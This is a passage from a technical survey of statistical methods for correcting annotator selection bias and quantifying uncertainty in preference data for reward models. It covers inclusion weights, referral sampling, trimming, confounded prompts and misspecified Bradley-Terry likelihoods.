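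The weighted model's small advantage of two points also has two possible causes. Its training gave each rater equal influence before applying the sortition weights, while the unweighted training counted every comparison equally and so gave prolific raters more influence. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from demographic balance.

The panel's larger advantage is harder to interpret. Each trained model received 3,538 updates, which is two passes over the full data but about 20 over the panel's comparisons and 12 over PRISM's US subset. The panel model ranked first, the US subset model second and the two full-pool models last, so the ranking also follows the number of passes. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel and subset models with fewer updates, until their parameters had moved about as far as those of the full-pool models, and the ranking held. Even then, the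 panel model made more than 12 passes over its data. They did not compare a model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters, which would have separated the effect of representativeness from that of repetition.

A later version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and describes the benefit as depending on the dataset. The single panel remains best on PRISM, but the weighted method is more competitive when training only on a panel discards much higher-quality data.

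### A participation model fitted to a reference survey

Another way to estimate the weights is to model participation directly. This requires a reference survey, which is a probability sample of the target population that records the same characteristics as the pool. The survey does not have to ask about preferences. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) explains a method that Chen, Li and Wu proposed in 2020. If the analyst had data on everyone in the population, the log-likelihood of who joined and who did not would be

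Σ_pool log(π_i / (1 − π_i)) + Σ_population log(1 − π_i),

where π_i is person i's participation probability, usually a logistic function of their characteristics. The first sum needs only the pool. The second covers the whole population, so Chen, Li and Wu replace it with a weighted sum over the reference survey, in which each respondent stands for one over their known inclusion probability. Maximising the result gives estimates of π_i, and the sampling weights are their inverses.

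Suppose the population in the two-group example is one million. A reference survey of 2,000 people, each representing 500, includes 1,000 members of each group. The fitted probabilities are 800/500,000 = 0.0016 for A and 200/500,000 = 0.0004 for B, so the ratio of the weights is again 1 to 4.

The survey's sampling error carries over into the weights. A survey of 2,000 people estimates the groups' shares with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Because the groups' preference rates differ by 0.5, this contributes a standard error of about 0.006 to the estimated rate, raising the total only from 0.018 to 0.019. With a million labels, however, the reference survey would be the main source of random error.

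A participation model can use characteristics missing from the census. A developer could commission a survey on how often people use chatbots or whether they like long responses, then ask annotators the same questions. If the survey answers explain both who becomes an annotator and what people prefer, weights based on them correct for a difference that weights based on age and sex would miss.

The model must also correctly describe how participation depends on these characteristics. A plain logistic regression leaves out interactions unless the analyst adds them. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) instead builds weights from the pool and a reference survey using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Analysts without individual survey records can estimate a participation model from population totals alone, although the estimates differ somewhat from survey-based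 ones.

*Anchoring Convenience Survey Samples to a Baseline Census for Vaccine Coverage Monitoring* (2025) compared a participation model with calibration, a family of methods that includes raking. In its simulations, both had acceptable bias and coverage, and they were equivalent when participation was high. The study's planners chose calibration because it needs fewer assumptions and no individual-level covariates. They also advised spending money on raising the participation rate rather than enlarging the sample. The comparison is only partly relevant to annotator pools, because the planners expected most people they approached to respond, whereas only a tiny fraction of the public labels data.

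### Annotators who recruit one another

Some platforms grow by referral, so a person's chance of joining depends on whom they know. Researchers who study populations without a membership list use a similar process called respondent-driven sampling, in which each participant recruits a few acquaintances. If people choose recruits at random from their contacts, a person's chance of entering the sample is proportional to their number of contacts. The standard correction therefore weights each person by one over that number.

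If members of A had 20 contacts each and members of B had 5, long chains of random referrals would produce a pool that was 80% A and 20% B. The weights of 1/20 and 1/5 again have a ratio of 1 to 4, so the estimated preference rate is 0.55. This calculation needs no census total, but every annotator must report their number of contacts accurately.

Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, list further conditions. The network must connect the whole population, relationships must be mutual, and the chains must run long enough, typically six or more rounds, for the choice of first participants to stop mattering. Random recruitment is the condition that most often fails, since people tend to refer others like themselves. Visokay and colleagues therefore asked participants to list their contacts and drew recruits from the list at random. In simulations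 and in a survey of Bangladeshi garment workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, this gave less biased estimates and better coverage than ordinary referral. A labelling company could recruit annotators the same way through its referral scheme.

*Graph-Preference Learning*, another ICML 2026 paper, uses the social, institutional, geographic or platform links among annotators to weight their feedback when training preference models. In experiments on simulated networks and language-model preference data, this method came closer to the target population's preferences than standard training and reduced performance differences between language groups. It requires data on how annotators are connected, so it cannot be used with public preference datasets that do not reliably identify them.

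### Feedback that users volunteer

Product feedback adds another kind of selection, because users give feedback on only a few of the responses they see. Developers have better data here than for a crowd platform, because their logs include the responses that received no feedback. They can use these logs to estimate how the chance of feedback varies with the prompt and response.

*CausalRM*, from March 2026, uses this chance, called a propensity, to reweight the training data for a reward model. It starts from the idea that users are more likely to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about, which leaves mild reactions under-represented. It separately corrects the loss for users who give the wrong feedback by mistake.

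Silent signals are harder to use. When a user copies a response, the user probably liked it, but most users who like a response don't copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the product of two hidden events, liking the response and being inclined to act. They train one model for the probability p of liking and another for the probability t of acting. For an uncopied response, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

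p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

With p = 0.5 and t = 0.2, this is 0.44, so training counts the response as 44% liked and 56% disliked. It then updates both models and repeats the calculation.

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct, but the data do not guarantee that they are. A copying rate of 10% fits p = 0.5 and t = 0.2 as well as it fits p = 0.2 and t = 0.5, and the next round of training returns whichever pair it started with. Telling the two pairs apart requires outside knowledge, such as an assumption about which features affect only copying.

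Their experiments used three public datasets with explicit ratings. They converted the ratings to liked or disliked, simulated which liked responses users would copy, and hid the remaining labels. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained on test data with all labels intact.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
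| Treat uncopied as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best alternative tested | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse-propensity weighting helped little because the version tested still counted uncopied responses as disliked. The new method's advantage over that naive treatment was largest when users rarely copied responses they liked. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the responses they liked, and 0.10 when they copied 90%. When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with their method and 0.84 with the naive one.

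Both papers model which responses attract feedback, but not who uses the product. If members of group A are four times as likely as others to be users, the reward model will still over-represent A's preferences, even if the propensities for copying a response are exactly right.

### Weights for quality or a benchmark

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* weights examples by their usefulness for a target task, learning the weights by calculating how a small change in each one would affect the trained model's loss on a target dataset. With 155,577 human comparisons for training and a target of science, mathematics and coding questions, the learned weights reduced the loss on held-out questions to 0.578, 15% lower than unweighted training. The best method that discarded examples reached 0.619. The weights favour examples that help with technical questions, regardless of who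 supplied them.

The same technique could in principle correct for selection if the target dataset contained labels from a random sample of the population. Unlike raked weights, the weights would then depend on the labels, so an estimate of J would have to account for that.

Other methods try to detect wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a reliability w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the observed label to wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that label. At w = 1 the label counts normally, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as the opposite label. In the paper's tests, the model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

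This approach assumes that each comparison has one true preference, so it can mistake a minority opinion for an error. Luo and colleagues prove that when each comparison has one label, which is as likely to be flipped as not, no test for a flipped label can have an error rate below 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the reward contrast. In the two-group example, the population's contrast is 0.20, so the error rate is at least 45%, barely better than guessing.

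Weights that penalise disagreement can therefore make selection bias worse. In the pool of 1,000, group B makes up 20% of the annotators but casts 140 of the 300 votes for response 2, the less popular answer. Halving the weight of those 300 votes would reduce B's share of the total weight to 15% and raise the estimated preference rate from 0.70 to 0.82, further from the population's 0.55.

Choosing annotators for their expertise has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a reliability parameter and send comparisons to the people whose answers should be most informative. If the software assigns comparisons at random with unequal probabilities and records those probabilities, an analyst can later weight the answers by their inverses. If it always picks the top-ranked annotator, some people have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot recover their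 views.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* has a different aim, which is fairness among annotators. Its method infers from the comparisons alone which mixtures of opinion groups could have produced them, then trains the language model to reflect those groups in proportion. The proportions describe the people who supplied the comparisons, so in the two-group example even a perfect estimate would be 80% A and 20% B.

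A developer who wants both quality and representativeness can adjust for quality within each group. In the two-group example, the developer would lower the weights of B's inconsistent annotators and raise those of its other members so that the group's total stays at 500, half of the overall weight. The result is right only if B's consistent annotators have the same preferences as its inconsistent ones.

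## What wrong or missing inclusion probabilities do to coverage

The rescaling algorithm treats the sampling weights as fixed. Williams and Savitsky developed it for surveys whose agencies publish an inclusion probability, always above zero, for each person sampled. Annotator weights are estimates and may be wrong. Some errors in the weights change how much the weighted estimate varies across samples, which an analyst can measure by resampling annotators. Other errors bias the estimate, and resampling cannot reveal this because every resample has the same bias as the pool.

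### Weights estimated from the data

In the two-group example, weights calculated from the actual pool and census totals keep the balance between the groups constant, as quotas do. If the analyst then resamples 1,000 annotators with one label each without recalculating the weights, the estimate of J is about 410 instead of 312, and the interval is too wide.

The interval can also be too narrow if the group shares come from a reference survey. The survey's sampling error shifts all the weights in a group together, and resampling annotators with fixed weights does not account for this error.

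| Source of the group shares | Annotators | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 1,000 | 94% |
| Survey of 2,000 people | 1,000 | 93% |
| Survey of 200 people | 1,000 | 82% |
| Survey of 2,000 people | 100,000 | 43% |

The estimate is centred correctly in every row. Coverage is lowest in the last row because the 100,000 labels add little sampling error and most of the error comes from the survey.

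An analyst can correct the width by repeating the weighting inside each replicate. This means recalculating the weights for each half-sample of annotators, using a fresh resample of the reference survey if there is one, and then adding up the weighted scores. With census totals, this gives a J of about 312. The Williams and Savitsky algorithm can use such replicate weights in place of cluster and stratum labels. The method assumes the participation model includes the right characteristics. If the model omits one, every replicate has the same bias.

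Stacked estimating equations do the same job with algebra. Let α be the parameters of the participation model and u_i(α) person i's contribution to the equation that estimates them. The analyst solves two equations together:

Σ w_i(α) s_i(θ) = 0 and Σ u_i(α) = 0.

Applying the sandwich formula to the pair replaces the weighted score total S in J with S + DK⁻¹U, where U is the total of the u_i, K is the negative of the expected derivative of U with respect to α, and D is the expected derivative of S with respect to α. With census totals in the two-group example, the extra term subtracts each group's average score (0.25 for A and −0.25 for B) from its members' scores. Only the variation within groups remains, so J is again 312. This correction needs a smooth participation model that uses the right characteristics and has far fewer parameters than there are annotators.

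### Selection on preferences within a group

Now suppose the members of B who become annotators prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.45, while the rate for all of B is still 0.30. This happens if members of B who prefer response 1 are 1.9 times as likely to join as the other members. The weights still give each group half of the total, so the weighted rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.625. The weighted contrast is 0.51, but the population contrast is 0.20.

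Rescaling gives this estimate the correct standard deviation, which is 0.086 for 1,000 annotators who join at random and give one label each. The bias of 0.31 is 3.6 times as large. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the coverage of such an interval. For a nominal level of 90% it becomes

coverage = Φ(1.645 − b) − Φ(−1.645 − b),

where b is the bias divided by the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

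| Labels | Standard deviation | b | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.272 | 1.1 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 3.6 | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 11.4 | almost 0% |

As Meng observes, the large variance of a small sample gives some protection against bias, which more labels remove.

The analyst could not detect this bias from the pool alone. The weighted group totals match the census, and further recruits from B would also prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.45. J measures how much annotators differ from one another, so it does not capture how they differ from people who did not join the pool. The analyst would need outside data, such as labels on the same comparisons from a small random sample of the population.

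### Meng's identity

Meng derived an exact expression for the error of any sample average. Let y_k be 1 if person k prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise, and let R_k be 1 if the person is in the pool and 0 otherwise. The pool is a fraction f = n/N of the population. The pool's average is the population mean of Ry divided by the population mean of R, which is f. Therefore

pool average − population average = (mean of Ry − f × mean of y) / f = Cov(R, y) / f.

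A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of y in the population and ρ is the data defect correlation, here between being in the pool and preferring response 1. The identity requires no assumption about how people entered the pool, only that their recorded answers are accurate.

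For a weighted average, the product of weight and inclusion takes the place of R:

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ.

CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights in the pool, and ρ_w is the correlation between weighted inclusion and preference. Weighting reduces the error by bringing ρ_w closer to zero and increases it by adding CV². Suppose the pool of 1,000 comes from a population of one million, and B's participants prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.45. Without weights, the error is 0.18 and the correlation is 0.011. Weighting cuts the correlation by two-thirds, to 0.0038, but CV² is 0.56, so the error falls by only 58%, to 0.075.

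A correlation ρ of 0.0038 is nearly four times the typical size in a simple random sample from a population of one million. In such samples ρ² averages 1/(N − 1), so a typical correlation is 0.001. Meng shows that the error of an unweighted average, measured in standard errors of a simple random sample of the same size, equals ρ√(N − 1). If ρ and the sampled fraction stay the same while the population grows a hundredfold, this relative error grows tenfold, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

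The bias also limits the effective sample size. A simple random sample of 44 people has a mean squared error of 0.55 × 0.45/44, about the same as the squared bias of 0.075². Adding annotators therefore cannot make the weighted estimate more accurate, on average, than one from 44 randomly chosen people. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 640 for the pool of 1,000 because, as Kawano and colleagues note, it does not include any remaining selection bias.

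Large weighted surveys have made errors of this kind. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake among US adults by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. An Axios-Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses per wave did much better, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

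Bradley and colleagues had already widened the intervals using each survey's design effect, which was 1.4 to 1.5 for the Facebook survey and 4.4 to 4.8 for Household Pulse. Household Pulse's weights included education and race, which the Facebook survey's left out, so the error remaining in Household Pulse suggests that respondents differed from non-respondents with the same recorded characteristics.

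An analyst could calculate these errors only because official counts existed. A pool contains no one with R = 0, so an analyst cannot tell from its data how R correlates with preference. Meng points out that if this were possible, the identity would give the exact error of any sample.

### People with no chance of joining

People without internet access cannot join a crowd platform, so their inclusion probability is zero. Weighting by inverse inclusion probability therefore cannot represent them, and the consistency theorem for the pseudo-posterior does not apply.

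Suppose a fifth of group B cannot join the pool, and these people prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.10. If B's overall rate is 0.30, the rate among members who can join must be 0.35. An analyst who matches the pool to the census gives those members the full weight of B, so the weighted rate is 0.575 and the contrast is 0.30 instead of 0.20. A correctly rescaled 90% interval then covers the population's contrast 66% of the time with 1,000 labels and about 1% with 10,000. The interval has the right width for the estimate's sampling variation but is centred on the wrong value. Rescaling cannot account for the people outside the pool because they contribute nothing to J.

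The size of the excluded group does limit the damage. Here 10% of the population is excluded, and the other 90% prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.60. The population's rate would be 0.54 if all the excluded people preferred response 2 and 0.64 if they all preferred response 1, so the contrast must lie between 0.16 and 0.58, apart from sampling error. To calculate this bound, the analyst must know the size of the excluded group and weight the other 90% correctly, but doesn't need to assume anything about the excluded people's preferences.

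A developer can also redefine the target population as people with internet access, or recruit the missing people. Household Pulse could contact only roughly 81% of listed households, because the Census Bureau had no phone number or email address for the rest. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home. These members typically made up about 1% of the final survey.

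### Extreme weights and trimming

When a group is badly underrepresented in the pool, its few members get very large weights. Suppose a third group makes up 5% of the population but supplies only two of 1,000 annotators, so each has a weight of 25. If the group's preferences are evenly split, these two people account for about half the variance of the estimated preference rate. There is a 50% chance that they vote the same way, and the pool then shows no variation within their group. The estimated preference rate is still correct on average, but when the two agree, an estimate of J based on variation within groups makes the standard deviation, and so the width of the interval, about 30% too small.

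Errors in the weights also matter more when the weights are large. Meng notes that inverse-probability estimates are very sensitive to these errors, because one inclusion probability that is much too low can make a single person dominate the result.

Analysts often respond by trimming, or capping the largest weights and spreading the excess over the other people. In the original two-group example, where participants are typical of their groups, capping B's weights at 2 instead of 2.5 raises A's to 0.75. The standard deviation of the contrast falls from 0.082 to 0.076. But group B now has only 40% of the total weight, so the contrast rises to 0.41, and coverage of the rescaled 90% interval falls from 90% to 14%. J includes the reduction in variance but not the new bias. Trimming to 2 lowers the mean squared error of the estimated preference rate only with fewer than about 32 annotators.

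Trimming looks better when the large weights are mistakes. In *Bayesian Predictive Inference in Logistic Regression with Covariates and Survey Weights*, Yang and Nandram (2026) simulated 1,000 samples of 200 people with a yes-or-no outcome. They scaled the weights to sum to Kish's effective sample size and aimed for 95% coverage. In one scenario, they picked ten people who had answered no and multiplied their weights by five. Their trimming rule capped weights at the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

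In that scenario, when the covariates predicted the outcome weakly, trimming roughly halved the average relative error, from 14.5% to 7.4%, and coverage was 96% without trimming and 97% with it. When the covariates predicted the outcome strongly, trimming reduced the error from 17.6% to 12.4%, but coverage fell from 91% to 81% because the intervals became much narrower. Ignoring the weights gave errors of 7.6% and 11.6%, about as good as trimming. These samples therefore had little selection bias for the weights to correct, and the results are weak evidence about pools that need strong correction.

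Yang and Nandram also estimated obesity from survey data on 1,867 Californians. Trimming raised the effective sample size from 498 to 1,301 and the estimated obesity rate from 19.6% to 22.6%. The unweighted estimate was 23.8%, so trimming undid about 70% of the change that weighting had made. The true rate is unknown, so we cannot tell which estimate was closest. A developer who trims annotator weights can at least report the contrast at several caps. If it moves steadily towards the unweighted value as the cap falls, the conclusion depends on the choice of cap.

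### Prompts that annotators write themselves

Even with the right weight for each person, a reward model can learn the wrong contrast if annotators choose their own prompts. Suppose participants are again typical of their groups, but members of B write about bereavement four times as often as members of A. After weighting by person, B supplies 80% of the weight on those prompts. The estimated preference rate for response 1 is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40. The corresponding contrast is −0.41, which has the wrong sign if the target is the whole population's preference between these responses.

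If the developer instead wants the preferences of people who write such prompts, 0.40 is the right rate. To estimate the preferences of the whole population, the label weight must also include the second-stage probability, which here is how often each person writes about bereavement. Someone who never writes about it has a second-stage probability of zero, so no weighting can supply that person's verdict.

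Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as confounding. They treat a prompt and its two responses as a treatment given to an annotator, and the preference as the outcome. Labels can be used to infer what people would prefer on other prompts only if nothing unobserved affects both the prompts a person judges and that person's preferences. Every relevant combination of prompt and responses must also have some chance of occurring. Their example is medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and are also more likely to prefer technical answers.

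Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on training sets of 30,000 comparisons built from Anthropic's HH dataset. One part of the dataset contains requests for help, labelled for helpfulness, and the other contains attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, labelled for harmlessness. An earlier project had added synthetic labels that judge each part by the other objective. They varied how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's objective. At 50% the two are unrelated, and at 100% the objective determines the type of prompt.

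The basic reward model received the objective as an extra input. A second model had a separate output for each objective, and its training discouraged internal features that could be used to predict the objective. The table gives accuracy on test comparisons where prompt type and objective match or differ.

| Matches in training | Basic: match | Basic: differ | Modified: match | Modified: differ |
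|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

Stronger confounding improved accuracy on familiar combinations and reduced it on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests only on data collected in the same way would see only the improvement. The modified model helped only when training still included some mismatched examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also gave their models the annotator's true objective, which real datasets seldom record.

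The experiment measured accuracy, not coverage, but the same confounding would shift the centre of a credible set. Rescaling would not correct this shift, because H and J are computed from the confounded labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses at random across a representative population. A developer who wants natural prompts could collect them from users and assign them at random to annotators, including people who would not have written them.

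### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model of people's preferences. The preference model first predicts a rate for each group in the population. The weighted labels then correct the average prediction:

estimated rate = Σ_g P_g m_g + (1/n) Σ_i w_i (y_i − m_i).

P_g is group g's share of the population, m_g is its predicted rate, m_i is the prediction for annotator i, and the weights sum to n. In the original example, if the weights are right but the preference model wrongly predicts 0.70 for everyone, the average residual is 0.10 in A and −0.40 in B. The correction is then −0.15, and the estimate is 0.55. If the weights are wrong but the model correctly predicts 0.80 for A and 0.30 for B, the residuals average zero in each group and the estimate is again 0.55.

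One of the two parts can therefore be wrong, but both depend on the annotators being typical of people with the same recorded characteristics. If B's annotators prefer response 1 at a rate of 0.45, a preference model fitted to them predicts 0.45 for all of B. The residuals again average zero, and the estimate is 0.625, the same as with weighting alone. The method also cannot account for people who had no chance of joining unless the preference model extrapolates to them correctly.

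An analyst would apply the method to a reward model by replacing votes with scores and finding the parameters that make the corrected total zero. This gives an estimating equation rather than a weighted likelihood, so a posterior requires a separate construction.

### Joint models of inclusion and response

León-Novelo and Savitsky model inclusion directly. If π is a person's inclusion probability, y the response, and κ the parameters linking them, the distribution in the sample is

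p(y, π | in sample) = π p(π | y, κ) p(y | θ) / E[π],

where the average in the denominator is over the population and depends on θ and κ. Covariates are left out here for simplicity. This is an ordinary likelihood for the sampled data, so in large samples the posterior has the right width without rescaling, provided both models are correct.

They tested the method on a linear regression with 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. The joint model's 95% intervals covered the slope 94.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the pseudo-posterior without rescaling. When inclusion probabilities varied more, coverage was 92.6% and 83.9%, respectively. The joint model did well even though it assumed the wrong distribution for those probabilities. In the first setting, though, its mean squared error was twice the pseudo-posterior's, 0.22 against 0.11.

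León-Novelo and Savitsky (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Estimation under Dependent and Informative Cluster Sampling*, extended the approach to two-stage samples by adding a term for each cluster to both the response model and the inclusion model. For preference data, the clusters would be annotators, so each annotator would have a term in both models. They worked out the details for linear regression, so a Bradley-Terry version would need its own derivation.

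The main obstacle for annotator pools is that the method needs each sampled person's inclusion probability. For a yes-or-no label, let κ now be a single number, the logarithm of how many times as likely people who prefer response 1 are to join. The joint model then implies

log-odds among participants = log-odds in the population + κ.

For the atypical B annotators, the population's log-odds of −0.85 and κ = 0.65 add up to −0.20, and labels alone determine only this sum. If an agency had published inclusion probabilities that reflected this selection, the analyst could estimate κ by comparing those probabilities between people who gave different answers. Weights based on group membership assign the same probability to every member of B, so the comparison within B gives κ = 0 and the model returns −0.20 instead of the population's −0.85.

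Referral schemes can provide some of the missing information. Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, study participants who prefer to recruit certain kinds of contacts. For a single yes-or-no characteristic, suppose a recruiter is φ times as likely to choose a contact who has it as one who doesn't. If a person has d₁ contacts with the characteristic and d₀ without it, their chance of entering the sample is proportional to φd₁ + d₀ if they lack the characteristic and φ(φd₁ + d₀) if they have it.

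If φ is 2 and two people each have five contacts of each type, the one with the characteristic is twice as likely to enter the sample. Weighting by one over the number of contacts would wrongly give them equal weights. Reinoso and colleagues extend the model to several characteristics and estimate how strong the preferences are from records of who recruited whom. In their simulations, this method gave better estimates than methods that assume random recruitment or allow for only one characteristic. For annotators, the characteristic could be enthusiasm for chatbots, but the developer would have to measure it among both recruits and their contacts.

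### Bounding the contrast

If nobody can estimate κ, the analyst can assume a range for it and report every contrast consistent with that range. For example, if people in each group who prefer either response are at most twice as likely to join as those who prefer the other, the population's odds in that group lie between half and twice the odds among participants.

| | Rate among participants | Lowest population rate | Highest population rate |
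|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Group B | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Population | 0.625 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Contrast | 0.51 | −0.09 | 1.12 |

The range from −0.09 to 1.12 contains the true contrast of 0.20, but it also contains zero, so under this assumption the labels are not enough to determine which response the population prefers. The odds among participants are 4 in A and 0.82 in B, and the contrast could be zero once the assumed factor reaches √(4 × 0.82) = 1.81.

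The range does not yet account for sampling error. With 1,000 annotators and census weights, extending each end by 1.645 standard errors gives −0.20 to 1.28. If the assumed factor is correct, this wider range contains the population's contrast in at least about 90% of large samples. It is more than five times as wide as the ordinary rescaled interval, which runs from 0.37 to 0.65 and does not contain the population's contrast.

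Some conclusions still hold under the same assumption. If 90% of participants in both groups prefer a response, its contrast is 2.20 and the bounds are 1.50 and 2.89. Both bounds are positive, so the population must prefer that response unless selection is much stronger than assumed.

The factor of 2 has to come from outside the pool. Meng suggests using similar studies where the truth later became known. For example, state results from one election can be used to form a prior on the selection bias in polls for the next. A developer could pay a small random sample of the population to label some of the same comparisons, estimate κ for each group from those labels, and use the spread of the estimates to set a range for the remaining comparisons. This assumes that selection is similar across comparisons. An analyst who thinks κ is more likely to be near zero than near the limits can put a prior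 on it. The result is a single posterior interval, but its coverage depends on that prior.

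## When the preference likelihood is wrong

A developer who knows every inclusion probability can still fit the wrong model to the labels. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one reward function explains everyone's choices and, in its usual form, that the labels are independent. Rescaling corrects the width of the credible set when labels are dependent, but it does not move the set's centre, which may be wrong if no single reward function fits the population.

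### A wrong variance and a wrong mean

A label has only two values, so the preference rate p also determines the label's variance, p(1 − p). If the model predicts the right rate for every comparison, the pseudo-posterior's width can be wrong only because of the weights, the sampling design or dependence between labels. All of these enter J, so the sandwich covariance accounts for them. In the earlier example with 50 people and 20 labels each, J was nine times H, but the estimate was still centred on the population's contrast of 0.20.

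The likelihood's mean is wrong when no set of rewards reproduces the population's preference rates on all comparisons. The fitted model then overpredicts the rate for some comparisons and underpredicts it for others, and the weighted scores sum to zero only because these errors cancel. In large samples, a rescaled 90% set contains the pseudo-true contrast about 90% of the time, but it can miss the population's actual preference log-odds.

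A single comparison cannot produce this error, because one contrast can match any preference rate. Three responses to the same prompt form three pairs but have only two free contrasts, so the model restricts the rates. A neural reward model shares its parameters across prompts, which adds many more restrictions.

### Freedman's objection and a reply

In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006, reprinted 2009), the statistician David Freedman criticized the routine use of sandwich covariances. He argued that the sandwich adds little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics, and the sandwich ignores bias, which may be large.

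The second half of this argument carries over to annotator data, but the first half does not, because unequal weights and repeated labels make the usual standard errors wrong even when the model is correct.

King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, treat a noticeable difference between the usual and robust standard errors as a warning sign. They argue that it takes considerable optimism to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. In preference data, the weights and clusters create such a difference by themselves, so it does not show that the mean is wrong.

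Other statisticians reply that a parameter can be worth estimating even if the model is false. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, define the target as the parameter value that minimises the expected loss over the population:

θ(P) = the θ that minimises E_P[loss(θ; label, comparison)].

This value exists under weak conditions whether or not the model is true, and the sandwich gives valid large-sample inference for it. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) call such a quantity a regression functional in *Assumption Lean Regression*. For Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues likewise defined the population's Bradley-Terry scores as the ones that minimise the cross-entropy loss, and they used the sandwich because it does not require the model to hold.

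Buja and colleagues accept that a well-defined quantity may still be useless, and offer a test of when it has a clear meaning. They call a functional well specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the regressors. In a reward model, the regressor is the comparison shown to the annotator. A reward contrast is well specified if it would stay the same had the annotators compared other pairs of responses. Otherwise, it reflects both the population's preferences and the developer's choice of comparisons.

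### A population of different Bradley-Terry choosers

In the two-group example, the average of the groups' contrasts is 0.27, but the population's contrast is 0.20. With one pair of responses, a Bradley-Terry model can match the population's preference rate of 0.55 exactly.

We now add response 3, a longer secular message that differs from response 1 as response 1 differs from response 2. Each group's choices follow its own Bradley-Terry model, so the group's log-odds for response 3 over response 2 are twice those for response 1 over response 2.

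| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Population | Population log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 3 over 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds in the last row would have to equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.40 and corresponds to a rate of 0.60. The population's rate is only 0.55, because A's rate can rise only a little above 0.80 while B's falls further.

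*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves in general that a mixture of Bradley-Terry choosers need not be Bradley-Terry. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities of preferring 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 have the same product as the probabilities of the reverse preferences, because the same rewards appear in both products. Here the products differ, at 0.137 and 0.111.

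If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the pseudo-true contrast between responses 1 and 2 is 0.13, even though the population's log-odds for that pair are still 0.20 and the weights are correct. With one label from each of 1,000 randomly chosen people, a nominal 90% interval contains 0.20 about 80% of the time. With 10,000 people, coverage falls to about 21%.

### Three groups with cyclic rankings

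A wrong mean can also completely hide a majority preference. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses from best to worst, the first as a, b, c, the second as b, c, a, and the third as c, a, b. In any pair, each group chooses its higher-ranked response 90% of the time.

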